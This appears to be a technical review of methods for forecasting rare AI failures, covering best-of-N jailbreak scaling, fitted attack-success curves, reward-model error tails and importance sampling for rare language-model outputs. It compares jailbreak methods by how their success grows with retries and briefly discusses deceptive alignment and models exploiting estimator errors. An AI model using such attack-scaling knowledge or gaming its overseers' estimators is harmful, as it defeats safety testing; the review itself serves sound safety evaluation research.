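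CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps can be so narrow that a sample will probably miss them all. If it does, no curve fitted to the sampled slopes can reveal the steep ones. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident, for example when a computer rounds a tiny slope down to zero. A user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the classifier is robust or the method has failed.

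*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that the score was intended for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can calculate slopes from the network's raw outputs, before the final step that turns them into probabilities, and can treat a rounding step as if it left the image unchanged. The paper tested this on a large classifier with two kinds of processing that mask gradients, coarser colors and JPEG compression. The scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the processing, so masking no longer inflated them. This answers the objection for masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that an informed user might be able to correct for such masking, and was more concerned about masking that goes unnoticed.

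Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, later calculated L exactly for some very small networks. For networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low, which would make the safe distance look about 59% too large. Taking the steepest slope in a random sample gave a value 42% too low, so the extreme value fit was only slightly better. For networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

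### Rewards and their errors

Tail shape also matters for reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Developers train language models to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for straying far from the original model. The reward for an answer is its true value plus an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high rewards while barely departing from its original behavior and without becoming more useful.

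Kwa and colleagues then examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to random text or to a chatbot's answers. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but the evidence was ambiguous for one reward model's scores on 30,000 random strings. The Hill estimator, a common way to estimate ξ, gave about 0.20 at the highest scores but fluctuated at lower ones. It is poorly suited to testing whether a tail is heavy, because it assumes that ξ is positive and because adding a constant to every score changes its estimate.

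The researchers could measure only the total reward, not the error within it. They took light-tailed rewards as a strong indication, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. Their theorem also uses a broader definition of "heavy-tailed" that includes the lognormal distribution, whose limiting ξ is 0. An accurate estimate of ξ = 0 would therefore not rule out the failure they describe.

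### When the score defines the failure

Extreme value methods have a better record when the score itself determines whether the system fails. For example, an image search system ranks pictures by their similarity to a query, and it makes an error whenever a wrong picture scores higher than the right one. These errors become more common as the collection grows. In *Web Scale on a Budget*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) used a random sample of 5 million pictures to predict how accurately five systems would search among 100 million.

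For each query, they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the similarity scores of the 200 or so most similar wrong pictures and extended it to the score of the right one. Similarity can't exceed 1, so they didn't allow ξ to be positive. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.005 on average, compared with 0.057 when they only counted the wrong pictures that outranked the right one in the sample. The average error stayed below 0.01 for all four choices of threshold.

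This case was favorable because the extrapolation was only 20-fold, the sample was drawn at random from the full collection, and averaging over more than 1,200 queries let errors in individual tails cancel. A forecast of a chatbot's single worst answer involves no such averaging.

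## How does risk grow when the same request is repeated?

Risk grows when a user repeats a request, because a model that refuses a thousand times may still comply the next time. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for AI safety, up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. It complied at least once with 41% of them within 100 tries, and with 78% within 10,000.

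Changing the prompt accounts for much of this growth. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 tries with varied prompts succeeded for 24% of the requests, about 3.5 times as many as 500 tries with identical wording. Randomness in the model's sampling also matters, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the success rate followed a simple curve,

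−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and extended it to 10,000, or to 7,200 for requests in images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

### A power law from many exponentials

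Let θ be the chance that one try at a given request succeeds, counting both the random changes to the prompt and the model's own sampling. If the tries are independent, the request holds out through all N of them with probability (1 − θ)^N. The share of requests that hold out is therefore

H(N) = average of (1 − θ)^N ≈ average of e^(−Nθ),

and the success rate is 1 − H(N).

Each term falls exponentially, but the average falls much more slowly, because the requests with high θ succeed early and those that remain have low θ. After N tries, nearly all requests with θ well above 1/N have succeeded and few with θ well below 1/N have, so H(N) is roughly the share of requests with θ below 1/N. Suppose the share of requests with θ below a given threshold halves each time the threshold falls tenfold, as from 0.01 to 0.001. Then every tenfold increase in tries halves H(N), which gives a power law,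 H(N) = cN^(−α), with α ≈ 0.3.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) credit Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that the growth in success rate over many tries depends almost entirely on the distribution of θ, the chance of success on a single try, near zero. An easy request will almost certainly succeed within 100 tries whether its θ is 0.25 or 0.75, so the difference between those values makes almost no difference to the growth.

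A straight line fitted to the early part of the curve can predict later tries poorly. Suppose that θ, the chance of a failure on each try, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 90% of requests and is 0.0001 for the other 10%. The share of requests that have not yet produced a failure falls from 55% after one try to 18% after ten. On logarithmic axes, a line through those two points predicts 2% after 1,000 tries. The true share is 9%, because most of the requests with θ = 0.0001 still have not produced a failure.

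Kazdan and colleagues add two statistical objections. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but the points on the curve all come from the same set of tries, and some are much noisier than others. In their tests, a straight-line forecast did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. But they fitted that line to the logarithm of the success rate itself, whereas the formula that Hughes and colleagues used can never exceed 100%, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues.

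### Fitting the distribution of θ

Kazdan and colleagues instead model the distribution of θ directly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do the same in a method called SABER. Both groups assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to

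θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

For small t, the share of requests with θ below t is proportional to t^α.

The tester makes n tries at each request and counts the successes, k. Instead of estimating each θ as k/n, which is often zero, the Beta-binomial model averages over all possible values of θ. This gives the probability of each count as

P(k) = C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n, and B is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tester picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over the fitted distribution gives, for large N,

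success rate = 1 − cN^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

Feng and colleagues usually got better forecasts by replacing c with the success rate they had already measured at n tries:

success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose that 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3. For 10,000 tries, (n/N)^α is 0.01^0.3, or about 0.25. The share of requests that have not succeeded is therefore forecast to fall from 40% to 10%, which gives a success rate of 90%. The forecast success rate would be 84% if α were 0.2 and 94% if α were 0.4.

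### How well SABER forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 requests, using three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates, then forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries from a random 100. Over the 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that used k/n as the value of θ. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.)

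The baseline is weak because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. Five of the 12 true rates were also above 98%, which left little room for the forecasts to be wrong. In the hardest case, SABER forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, so it overstated the share of requests that still had no success by about half. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high.

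The results for GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own judge show how much rankings can change with the number of tries. Each one-try rate in the table is the mean of the fitted Beta distribution, α/(α + β).

| Attack method | Fitted α | One try | 1,000 tries, forecast | 1,000 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 27% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 20% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
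| Text augmentation | 0.37 | 15% | 89.4% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM has the highest success rate of these methods on a single try but the lowest over 1,000 tries. Text augmentation overtakes it by 15 tries. A developer who compared the methods by their one-try rates would prepare for the wrong one. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula and these results imply the opposite.

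Repeating one request is quite different from trying many requests once each, which is what aggregate risk measures. With the fitted values for text augmentation, the chance that 50 tries all fail is only about 1 in 3,000 if each try uses a new randomly chosen request, but about 29% if every try repeats the same randomly chosen request, because that request may be a hard one.

The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. In some of the other three, too many requests almost never or almost always succeeded for the distribution to fit. Feng and colleagues also consider the case where some requests can never succeed, for instance because a filter always blocks them, so the success rate levels off below 100%. In the earlier example, if 10% of all requests can never succeed and α = 0.3 holds for the rest, the rate at 10,000 tries is about 82% instead of 90%.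 A test of 100 tries can hardly distinguish these requests from ones that rarely succeed, since a request with θ = 0.0001 would also show no success 99% of the time.

### When growth turns exponential

The opposite can happen too. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that attacks that insert extra text into the prompt can change the form of the curve. Without such an attack, the share holding out followed a power law. With one, it fell faster, roughly as

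H(N) ≈ CN^(−ν) e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure on each try. If no request has θ below a floor of about μ, none can hold out for much longer than 1/μ tries. Halder and colleagues saw this faster growth in the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a stronger GPT model still followed a power law under attack.

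A small floor under θ can make an extrapolation badly wrong. In the example with 60% success at 100 tries and α = 0.3, suppose that every θ includes a floor of 0.0005. Over the first 100 tries, the floor lowers the share of requests that have not yet succeeded from about 42% to 40%, which is less than the sampling noise in a benchmark of 159 requests. At 10,000 tries, extrapolating the power law gives a share of 10%, but the actual share is 0.07%.

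*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the exponential. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of θ is roughly normal across requests. Very small values of θ are then rarer than any power law implies, and the exponent α keeps growing slowly with N. On 400 requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. A forecast with a fixed α would then be too low, which may be why most of SABER's errors were underestimates.

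Biroli fitted this model to 100 random variations of each request and extended it to 10,000. For two Qwen models, the log error in the share of requests that had not yet produced a failure was 0.09, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for the Beta distribution. A log error of 0.29 means the forecast was off by a factor of about two. But the fit used 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request, to forecast only 10,000 answers. The result supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that a small test would be enough.

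Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the size of the benchmark. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once all the others have succeeded, H(N) is that request's (1 − θ)^N divided by the number of requests. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential phase started later when the subset was larger, as this explanation predicts. A strong attack that raises every θ would also make the phase start earlier, so the pattern Halder and colleagues found fits both accounts. The accounts differ about requests outside the benchmark. If Biroli is right, a larger benchmark would contain harder requests, some of which would take many more attempts to succeed.

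Errors by the judge can also produce a floor. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 2,000 adds about 0.0005 to every θ, which equals the floor in the example, and after 10,000 tries it will have wrongly flagged almost every request at least once. Such errors are common. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe and the other flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A human reviewer agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Halder and colleagues used a single model as the judge, so false flags could explain part of the exponential growth they found.

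Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand. This removes false flags but can distort the curve in another way, because their procedure stopped trying a request once the judge had flagged an answer. If a person later rejected the flag, the remaining tries had never been run, so for some models the success rate seemed to level off when it might have kept rising.

All these forecasts also assume that each try is an independent draw with the same θ. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes attackers who learn from earlier refusals.

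### Which requests deserve more tries?

The best way to spend a testing budget depends on whether the tester wants to forecast a rate or find individual failures. For a forecast at N tries, Kazdan and colleagues derive that a simple estimator has the least variance when the number of tries per request is proportional to

√(θ(1 − θ)^(2N−1)),

which is largest at θ = 1/(2N). Most of the budget should therefore go to hard requests. Since a tester doesn't know θ in advance, their procedure always tries the request with the fewest successes so far, and among those the one with the fewest tries. In simulations this helped most when there were many easy requests and a few very hard ones. On real data they found it difficult to separate the benefit of this procedure from that of the Beta fit.

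Adding requests can be more useful than adding tries per request. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with α = 0.4 and 10,000 total tries, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten tries at each of 1,000 requests.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) set out to find the failures themselves. They ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but far too few to identify all the prompts that contributed to it.

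They then trained a classifier on the text of the prompts and the results of the five-try run, and used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had not yet failed. Of these, 790 failed in the longer run. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of those failures, while a random tenth would be expected to contain 10%. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 18.7% of 214 such failures. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well, with 24% for the first model and 17% for the second.

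A low-ranked prompt may still be unsafe, since about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking. Some of these hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge, which agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers, because a single wrong flag in 150 tries is enough to count a prompt as a hidden failure.

Results from such a search are also risky to use in a forecast. Kazdan and colleagues show that the Beta fit remains valid when the choice of what to try next depends only on earlier outcomes. Ranking prompts by their text breaks that condition, because it gives extra tries to prompts that are likely to have a high θ for reasons the Beta model leaves out.

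## How does importance sampling count failures it has made common?

The forecasts described so far use data from an unaltered system, so they can estimate failures too rare to appear in the test only by extrapolating from a fitted curve. Importance sampling alters the system, or the inputs it receives, until the failure is common. The tester counts failures in the altered version and discounts each one by how much more likely the alteration made it. The tester can then observe failures instead of extrapolating, but only the forms of failure that the altered version produces.

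### Correcting for the alteration

Let f(x) be the probability that the original system produces the case x, which may be an input or an output. The failure probability p is the sum of f(x) over all the cases that count as failures. Let g(x) be the probability of the same case under the proposal, the altered distribution from which the tester samples. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

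p = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)], summed over the failures.

The right-hand side is an average over samples from the proposal. Each failure contributes its importance weight, w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and every other case contributes zero. From n samples, the estimate of p is therefore

(sum of the weights of the observed failures)/n.

If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every failure the original system can.

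How far a single estimate strays from p depends on the weights. Let W be the average weight of the failures that the original system would produce. Then

relative error = √[(W/p − 1)/n].

In naive sampling, g equals f, so every weight is 1 and the formula gives 1/√(np) for small p.

The error vanishes if every failure has a weight of exactly p. This happens when g(x) = f(x)/p for failures and zero otherwise, which is the original system's distribution restricted to failures. A single sample from this ideal proposal would give p exactly. But its formula contains p, the number the tester wants to find, and sampling from it by running the original system until it fails would take about 1/p runs per sample. A practical proposal can only approximate it, by producing failures often and in roughly the same proportions as the original system.

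Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and a proposal produces it 20% of the time without changing the relative frequencies of its different forms. Every failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.2, or 0.000005. A tester who draws 1,000 samples will see about 200 failures, which gives an estimate of 200 × 0.000005/1,000, or one in a million. W/p is 5, so the relative error is √(4/1,000), or about 6%. Naive sampling needs about 250 failures for the same accuracy, and therefore about 250 million samples.

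### A form of failure that the proposal misses

Now suppose the failure is leaking a password, and half of the leaks are in plain text and half in code. Each form has a true probability of one in two million. The proposal still produces plain-text leaks in 20% of samples, but coded leaks in only one sample in a billion.

A plain leak now has a weight of 0.0000025. The tester again sees about 200 leaks in 1,000 samples, all of them plain, and gets an estimate of one in two million. This is half the true value, yet the error calculated from the samples is still about 6%.

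The estimator is still unbiased, but that is little help in practice. A coded leak has a weight of 500, so in the one run in a million that includes such a leak, the estimate jumps to about 0.5. That overestimate balances all the runs that were too low. By the formula above, the true relative error is 50,000%, not 6%.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage. They warn that optimizing a proposal to produce more failures can concentrate it on a few easily found forms of failure, so a high failure rate under the proposal doesn't prove that the proposal is good.

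As a precaution, the tester can draw a tenth of the samples from the original system. No weight can then exceed 10, because g(x) is always at least a tenth of f(x). But the tester would still need about 20 million samples to see the first coded leak, ten times as many as with naive sampling.

### How many samples are enough?

Testers often check a set of weights by calculating the effective sample size,

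(Σw)²/Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. For 200 failures with equal weights it is 200. If one of them has a weight 100 times as large as the others, it falls to about 9, because that one failure dominates the estimate.

A low effective sample size is a warning, but a high one doesn't mean that the proposal covers every form of failure. In the password example it is 200, the highest possible value for 200 leaks, because the coded leaks never appeared and contributed no weights. Another common check is that the weights of all samples, including those without a failure, should average 1, but this wouldn't reveal the gap either, since the coded leaks account for only one two-millionth of the total.

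Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the apparent error is unreliable in general. They prove that for any chosen tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the apparent error will probably have fallen below the tolerance, however many samples an accurate estimate needs. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the proof matters more in principle than in practice. But they also found the apparent error misleading over a million samples in a simple example that used tosses of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

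They suggest checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, averaged over repeated runs, and accepting the sample size if this share is below about 1%. They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks evenly among N cases, but one case has about half of the true probability. With many samples, but far fewer than N, the largest share is small, but the estimate is usually only half of what it should be, as with the coded leaks.

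Their main result concerns the sample size itself. For a rare event, the required number of samples is roughly e^D, where

D = average of ln(w/p) over the failures that the original system would produce.

This D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For naive sampling, w is 1 and e^D is 1/p, or a million in the example. For the proposal with equal weights, e^D is 5, so a small multiple of that number of samples is enough.

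The rule works when ln(w/p) is similar for nearly all failures, and Chatterjee and Diaconis include a correction for how much it varies. In the password example, however, w/p is 2.5 for plain leaks and 500 million for coded ones. This makes e^D about 35,000, but a tester with 35,000 samples would almost certainly see no coded leak. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that handles such cases. As failures get rarer, the estimate converges to the true value if and only if n becomes much larger than w/p for nearly all the failures the original system would produce. In the example, n must be much larger than 500 million.

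A tester can't use either result to certify an estimate, because both require knowing the weights of failures that have not appeared. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that asking a practitioner to calculate D would be pointless, since people use importance sampling when they don't understand the target distribution well.

### A test with known answers

To find out how well importance sampling works on language models, researchers need rare events whose true probabilities they can measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), created such a test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied rare inputs to models that always output the token with the highest logit (the score a model gives each possible next token), so the same input always produced the same output.

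The task was to estimate the probability of a harmless event, that a random input would make the model output a particular target token. The three models were small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with one, two and four layers. The random inputs came from eight sources, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words and a prompt that asks the model to continue a pattern. Each source drew every token independently, so most inputs were nonsense, but their exact probabilities were easy to calculate.

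Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each source to measure each token's probability. They usually chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model runs. With that budget, naive sampling would find even the most common target only about half the time. The measured probabilities are less certain for the rarest targets, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

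Two of their methods use importance sampling:

- **The token-by-token method** (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) adjusts each position in the input separately. It multiplies the original probability of each token by e^(s/T), where s is the token's estimated average effect on the target's logit, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It alternates between sampling inputs and updating these averages.
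- **The random-walk method** (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) can also favor combinations of tokens. It multiplies the probability of each whole input by e^(logit/T), using the target's logit for that input. Because it can't sample from this distribution directly, it moves from input to input by replacing one token at a time, and accepts or rejects each move so that it visits inputs at the intended rates in the long run.

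The constant T, called the temperature, sets how far the proposal departs from the original inputs. A low temperature makes the target more common but increases the risk of missing other inputs that produce it. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long input, so if each of 33 tokens is 1.5 times as likely under the proposal, the input's weight is about one in 650,000. Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature on more common tokens, whose probabilities take less computation to measure.

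The other two methods don't need an input that produces the target. They use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the numbers that a network computes internally (its activations) or to its logits, and extends that distribution to the rare event:

- **The recombination method** (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) records the model's final activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, and calculates what fraction of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target.
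- **The normal-curve method** (Gaussian Logit Difference) measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It fits a normal distribution to this gap and estimates the chance that the gap closes.

When both parts contribute equally to an event of probability p, recombination needs about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. Recombination doesn't reduce the number of samples needed if only one part matters.

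### Which methods did best

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability/estimate.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave. The researchers therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before computing the loss, and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other target tokens.

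The table gives the average loss for each model. The last column gives a typical error, converted from a second reported measure, the squared difference between logarithms. The constant is the best single guess for all targets and stands in for naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
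| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| Token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

On average, both importance sampling methods beat both kinds of extrapolation at every model size. But the gains were modest, since even the best method was typically off by a factor of five on the largest model.

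The token-by-token method did best on the smallest model, and the random walk did best on the other two. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. A proposal that treats tokens separately can miss inputs whose tokens work only in combination. Results on the pattern-continuation prompt fit their explanation. On the one-layer model, the token-by-token method had a loss of 0.80, against 1.23 for the random walk. On the four-layer model, its loss was 2.30, against 0.55 for the random walk.

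Extra samples improved recombination only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so its main weakness was the assumption that the two parts are independent. Engineers made a similar mistake when they multiplied the failure rates of separately written flight programs.

The fitted formula complicates the comparison because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. A rerun of the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoided the formula by using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest targets, while recombination gave estimates that were too high, especially for those targets. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, recombination did best of the three earlier methods on the two-layer model.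 The ranking therefore depends partly on how an evaluator treats an estimate of zero, which could be the most dangerous error in a safety test if it only means that the search found nothing.

Both studies also examine settings very different from chatbot use. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could simply block a single unwanted token, whereas the failures that matter probably involve long answers or sequences of actions. Their method also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real users' prompts. They suggest generating the inputs with another language model, which could supply the probabilities. This difficulty doesn't arise for rare outputs, because the model under test supplies the probability of each output.

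### The limits of search

The quality of an importance sampling estimate depends on how well the tester can search for failures. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. But if red-teaming can't find an input that causes the failure, importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero.

They illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen result is computationally infeasible, but someone who understands the function can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that result as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

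Deceptive alignment is the AI failure that most resembles this. A deceptively aligned model behaves well when it seems to be in training and misbehaves only when it finds signs that it has been released. A search might never produce a convincing sign of release. Wu and Hilton suggest building an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real situation some small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

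They also want to use the estimates in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, a developer can train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. With an estimate that needs no example of a failure, training could reduce failures that nobody has found.

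This goal explains why ARC still prefers extrapolation, although importance sampling performed better in the comparison. The comparison may also understate what importance sampling can do. In a post about the paper, ARC says that the versions it used were relatively simple and that it didn't try more advanced ones because it was more interested in extrapolation.

### Estimates without samples

Later research has followed both approaches. Yang and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues have made estimates for rare inputs more computationally efficient in Wu and Hilton's setting. ARC has moved to simpler networks and tries to calculate probabilities from their structure.

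ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how such knowledge could help. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester could estimate this roughly from about three million samples, whereas naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸. The smaller sample is enough only if the conditions are independent, so the analysis has to establish independence rather than assume it.

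ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm use this kind of reasoning to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling in the worst case would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The principle is not yet a precise mathematical claim, because ARC has no formal definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning that the algorithm must use.

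The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with normally distributed inputs. Its method calculates approximately how each layer transforms the distribution of the inputs, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution.

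To test the new method on rare events, they estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. For about the same amount of arithmetic, naive sampling could run 5,695 inputs, so it was worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The new method's relative error was below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. It continued to beat naive sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

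These results depend heavily on the networks being wide, shallow and random. When estimating average outputs, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but its most detailed version did worse than sampling with eight. Training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues think handling trained networks will probably require a record of how training produced the weights, and they call this a key challenge even for multilayer perceptrons.

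ARC nevertheless plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This training would reward the model for exploiting any error in the estimator as well as for becoming safer. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate while the model is trained against it, which is harder to achieve than accuracy on a random network.

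## How rare a language model output has importance sampling measured?

Researchers have used importance sampling to measure output probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for simple events, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. For harmful answers, they have checked their estimates only down to about one in 10,000. A related method, which extrapolates from a trend, has reached probabilities of a few in 100,000 for mistakes in short pieces of code.

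These results come from three papers published in 2026. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model away from refusing and reweight its harmful answers. Yang and colleagues train a copy to produce the rare event, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz measure how often a failure occurs in an altered model where it is common, then use that to calculate its rate in the model where it is rare.

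| Approach | Events tested | What it relies on | What the researchers compared it with | Rarest event checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered copy | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | The copy fails in the same ways as the original | 10,000 ordinary outputs per query | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Trained copy | Chosen words, profanity | A training signal that covers every form of the event | Up to a million ordinary outputs, with next-token probabilities for the word events | About 1 in a billion |
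| Extended trend | Insecure code | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Counts from up to hundreds of thousands of ordinary outputs | A few in 100,000 |

### Why long outputs are hard to weight

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The importance weight is therefore a product too:

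w = [p(token 1)/q(token 1)] × [p(token 2)/q(token 2)] × …

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the proposal give each token after the same preceding text. A tester who can read these probabilities can calculate any answer's weight exactly.

Small disagreements between the two models compound over the length of an answer. Suppose the models typically disagree by about 10% on each token, so that the logarithm of each factor in the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose these disagreements are independent. Over L tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a variance of 0.01L. If this logarithm is roughly normal, the effective sample size is the number of samples multiplied by e^(−0.01L). That is 90% of the number of samples for answers of 10 tokens and 37% for answers of 100 tokens. For answers of 1,000 tokens, 22,000 samples give an effective sample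 size of about one.

Disagreements cause this problem only when they are uneven. If the proposal made every form of a failure more likely by the same factor, length would not matter. Yang and colleagues point out that a long prompt is not a problem in itself, because only generated tokens add factors to the product.

A model that reasons before it answers adds a factor for every token of reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation, the factors multiply across turns, and the tester also needs a simulated user to reply to the model. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but tested them only on single answers from models that don't reason first.

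### How often do models that refuse eventually comply?

Before estimating small probabilities, Angell and colleagues measured how much ordinary tests miss. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one greedy output, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled outputs. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

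| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the greedy test, but they differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples.

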